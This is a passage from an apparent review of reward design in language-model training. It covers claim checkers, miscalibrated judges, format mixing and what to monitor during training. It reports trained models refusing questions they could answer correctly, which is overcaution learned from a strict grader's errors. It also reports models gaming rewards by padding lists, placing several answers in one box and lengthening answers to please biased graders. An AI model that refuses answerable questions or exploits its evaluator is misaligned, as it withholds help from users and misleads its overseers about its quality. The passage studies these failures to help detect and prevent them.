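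The formula favours short answers. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right. A bare answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, so its average reward is 0.77 − 0.2 = 0.57 after the penalty for missing detail. A rich answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, so its average reward is only 0.36. The penalty would have to be about 0.4 for the two answers to have the same average reward.

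Wang and colleagues tried to restore the detail in two ways. First, they had a judge compare the amount of information in each answer with that in the untrained model's answer, but this did not noticeably increase the number of claims. Second, they made the reward depend on the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Rewarding the share of supported claims, instead of requiring all of them to be right, slightly improved the accuracy of individual claims but helped little with whole answers.

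In the FactScore result, a refusal counts as correct because it makes no claims. Human checks found that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of these questions. Roughly 30 of the 44 points may therefore come from refusals, in which case only about one in five attempted answers was free of errors.

The study shows that a rule for short answers and a claim checker for long ones can work in the same training run. However, it doesn't compare this design with a single evaluator. It also doesn't compare mixed training with training on each length separately, so it doesn't show whether the short questions helped with the long ones.

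### How twelve verdicts can change answers to hundreds of questions

An evaluator's mistakes during training can affect the policy's answers to questions that were not in its training data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One evaluator, Qwen3.5-9B, judged answers without a reference.

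At its normal setting, this judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the probability of correctness the judge required until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, Llama declined to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had previously named correctly and that had not appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined, so training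 had not erased this knowledge.

To test whether those few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance used a less strict grader, which accepted as many answers as a comparison with the references would. They changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all. Llama's overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%.

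GRPO's reward normalisation helps to explain why even a small number of verdicts matters. The policy wrote eight answers to each question. If the grader rejects "Rome" seven times and the eighth reply is "I don't know", the rewards are seven zeros and 0.5. After normalisation, "I don't know" has an advantage of about +2.5. If the grader accepts "Rome", the rewards are seven ones and 0.5, and the advantage is about −2.5. Each question came up about five times during training, so the policy had many chances to learn to decline questions of this kind.

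When a grader's mistakes follow no pattern, a policy trained with it hardly learns to exploit them on new questions. One grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code calculated from the question and answer. After the policy was trained, this grader accepted about 84% of its wrong answers to training questions but only 35% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. If a grader prefers a certain form of answer, the policy can use that form for any question. Graders that favoured long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

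Adding judges does not necessarily help. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the former-state capitals in one model tested and 95% in the other, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Grading by exact match to a reference answer can also cause refusals. On one dataset, string matching rejected 37–39% of the correct answers, and four of six runs with a Qwen model ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

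Yue and Vance taught models when to decline without using real reference answers. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this worked as well as using the real references, and the trained models declined only about one in ten of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they knew.

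All of these experiments used short answers. A claim checker that often rejects true statements about one subject might similarly teach a model to leave that subject out of its reports, but the study did not test this.

### Mixing answer formats can help or hurt

A model that answers a question correctly in a familiar format can still fail in an unfamiliar one, which is a reason to train on several formats. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against simply mixing them. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions in three formats: multiple choice, a short written answer, or a ranked list of possible answers. The table gives accuracy in each format. A language model checked the written answers and lists, and a list counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

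| Training format | Multiple choice | Written answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Written answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| List | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% |
| Multiple choice and written answer | 12.8% | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| Multiple choice and list | 39.7% | 46.9% | 61.5% |

In this table, one mixed model matched or exceeded the specialists on both multiple choice and lists. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that mixing is not particularly effective, because mixed training rarely beat the best single-format training, but that is too negative for these two formats. Some of the mixed model's gain on lists may come from listing more answers, an average of 10.3 compared with the specialist's 5.9. With a reward that also favoured placing the right answer early, the mixed model's lists were shorter than the specialist's, and its accuracy was lower,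 at 57.3% compared with 61.6%.

Training on written answers probably gave poor results more because of the reward than because of mixing formats. The model trained only on written answers also did badly. The rule gave full credit if the reference appeared anywhere in the answer, and the policy often put several answers into one box. Developers should therefore check that each format's reward works on its own before concluding that mixing caused the poor results.

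Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, then trained the 9-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B to reproduce the correct answers, so there was no reward for the model to exploit. The last column shows how often the model could answer the same question in all four formats.

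| Training data | Multiple choice | Open question | Correct in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.1% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The second and third rows used the same number of training examples, so the gain from 12.1% to 17.8% comes from the variety of formats rather than more training. For the third row, the researchers chose the questions on which the untrained model's results differed most between formats. Expanding only these questions provided 75% of the gain from expanding every question, with less than half the training data.

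The benefit was smaller on a separate set of reasoning tasks, where accuracy on open questions rose only from 23.4% to 24.6% with full training. The results support rewriting some training questions in several formats. But Liu and colleagues tested only questions with short, checkable answers, so the results do not show that a model trained on short answers such as dates will write better reports.

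### What to monitor during training

The final reward did not reliably predict test performance across the medical models that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning (the correlation was −0.27). When they simplified the instructions for one judge, the model being trained received higher rewards with vague or grouped answers, but its score for ranking the right answer near the top fell from 48.7% to 26.2%.

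Developers should track answer length separately for each format and compare it with the untrained model's. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, chat answers grew longer but mathematics answers barely changed, so an average over all prompts would have partly hidden the growth. For factual reports, counting the true claims in each answer also helps developers see whether the model has become more accurate merely by writing less. For lists, they should track the number of items, because rewards for lists led several of the medical models to write more than 700 items per question on average.

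A length penalty can shorten answers too much. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1 − 0.3 × (number of items − 1), with a minimum of zero, so a list of five items received no reward. The lists shrank to one or two items, and the share of lists containing the right answer fell by roughly half in the four models they tested.

A developer has to count refusals by kind of question as well as by length and format. Only 17 of Yue and Vance's 750 training questions concerned capitals of former states. If the model refused every question in this category, the refusal rate on a test set with the same mix would rise by at most 2.3 points. Before training, the developer can run the evaluator on answers that the untrained model gives consistently, or that people have confirmed as correct, and look for categories with many rejections. During training, the developer can prevent the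 model from declining a sample of questions to check whether it can still answer them correctly.

The prompt also affects refusals. Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of a model's training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer declined any of the unanswerable questions. Developers should therefore measure refusals with the prompts that real users will send.

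Finally, the developer needs fresh labels on answers from the current policy in every format, because labels on older answers do not show how well the evaluator judges new behaviour. People can label a sample at several checkpoints, or a judge from another model family can label it if people check some of its verdicts. If the reward for reports rises but the fresh labels do not improve, the policy is probably exploiting the evaluator, and the developer should pause training to fix the problem.

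Performance can also improve at different rates for different formats. In one of Yin and colleagues' mixed runs, accuracy on a coding test rose from 46% after five passes through the training data to 81% after ten, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 11% to 40%. In the run on chat alone, MATH500 accuracy hardly changed over the last five passes, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 45% to 61%. A developer who stopped training when the short answers stopped improving would have missed much of the gain on the longer ones.
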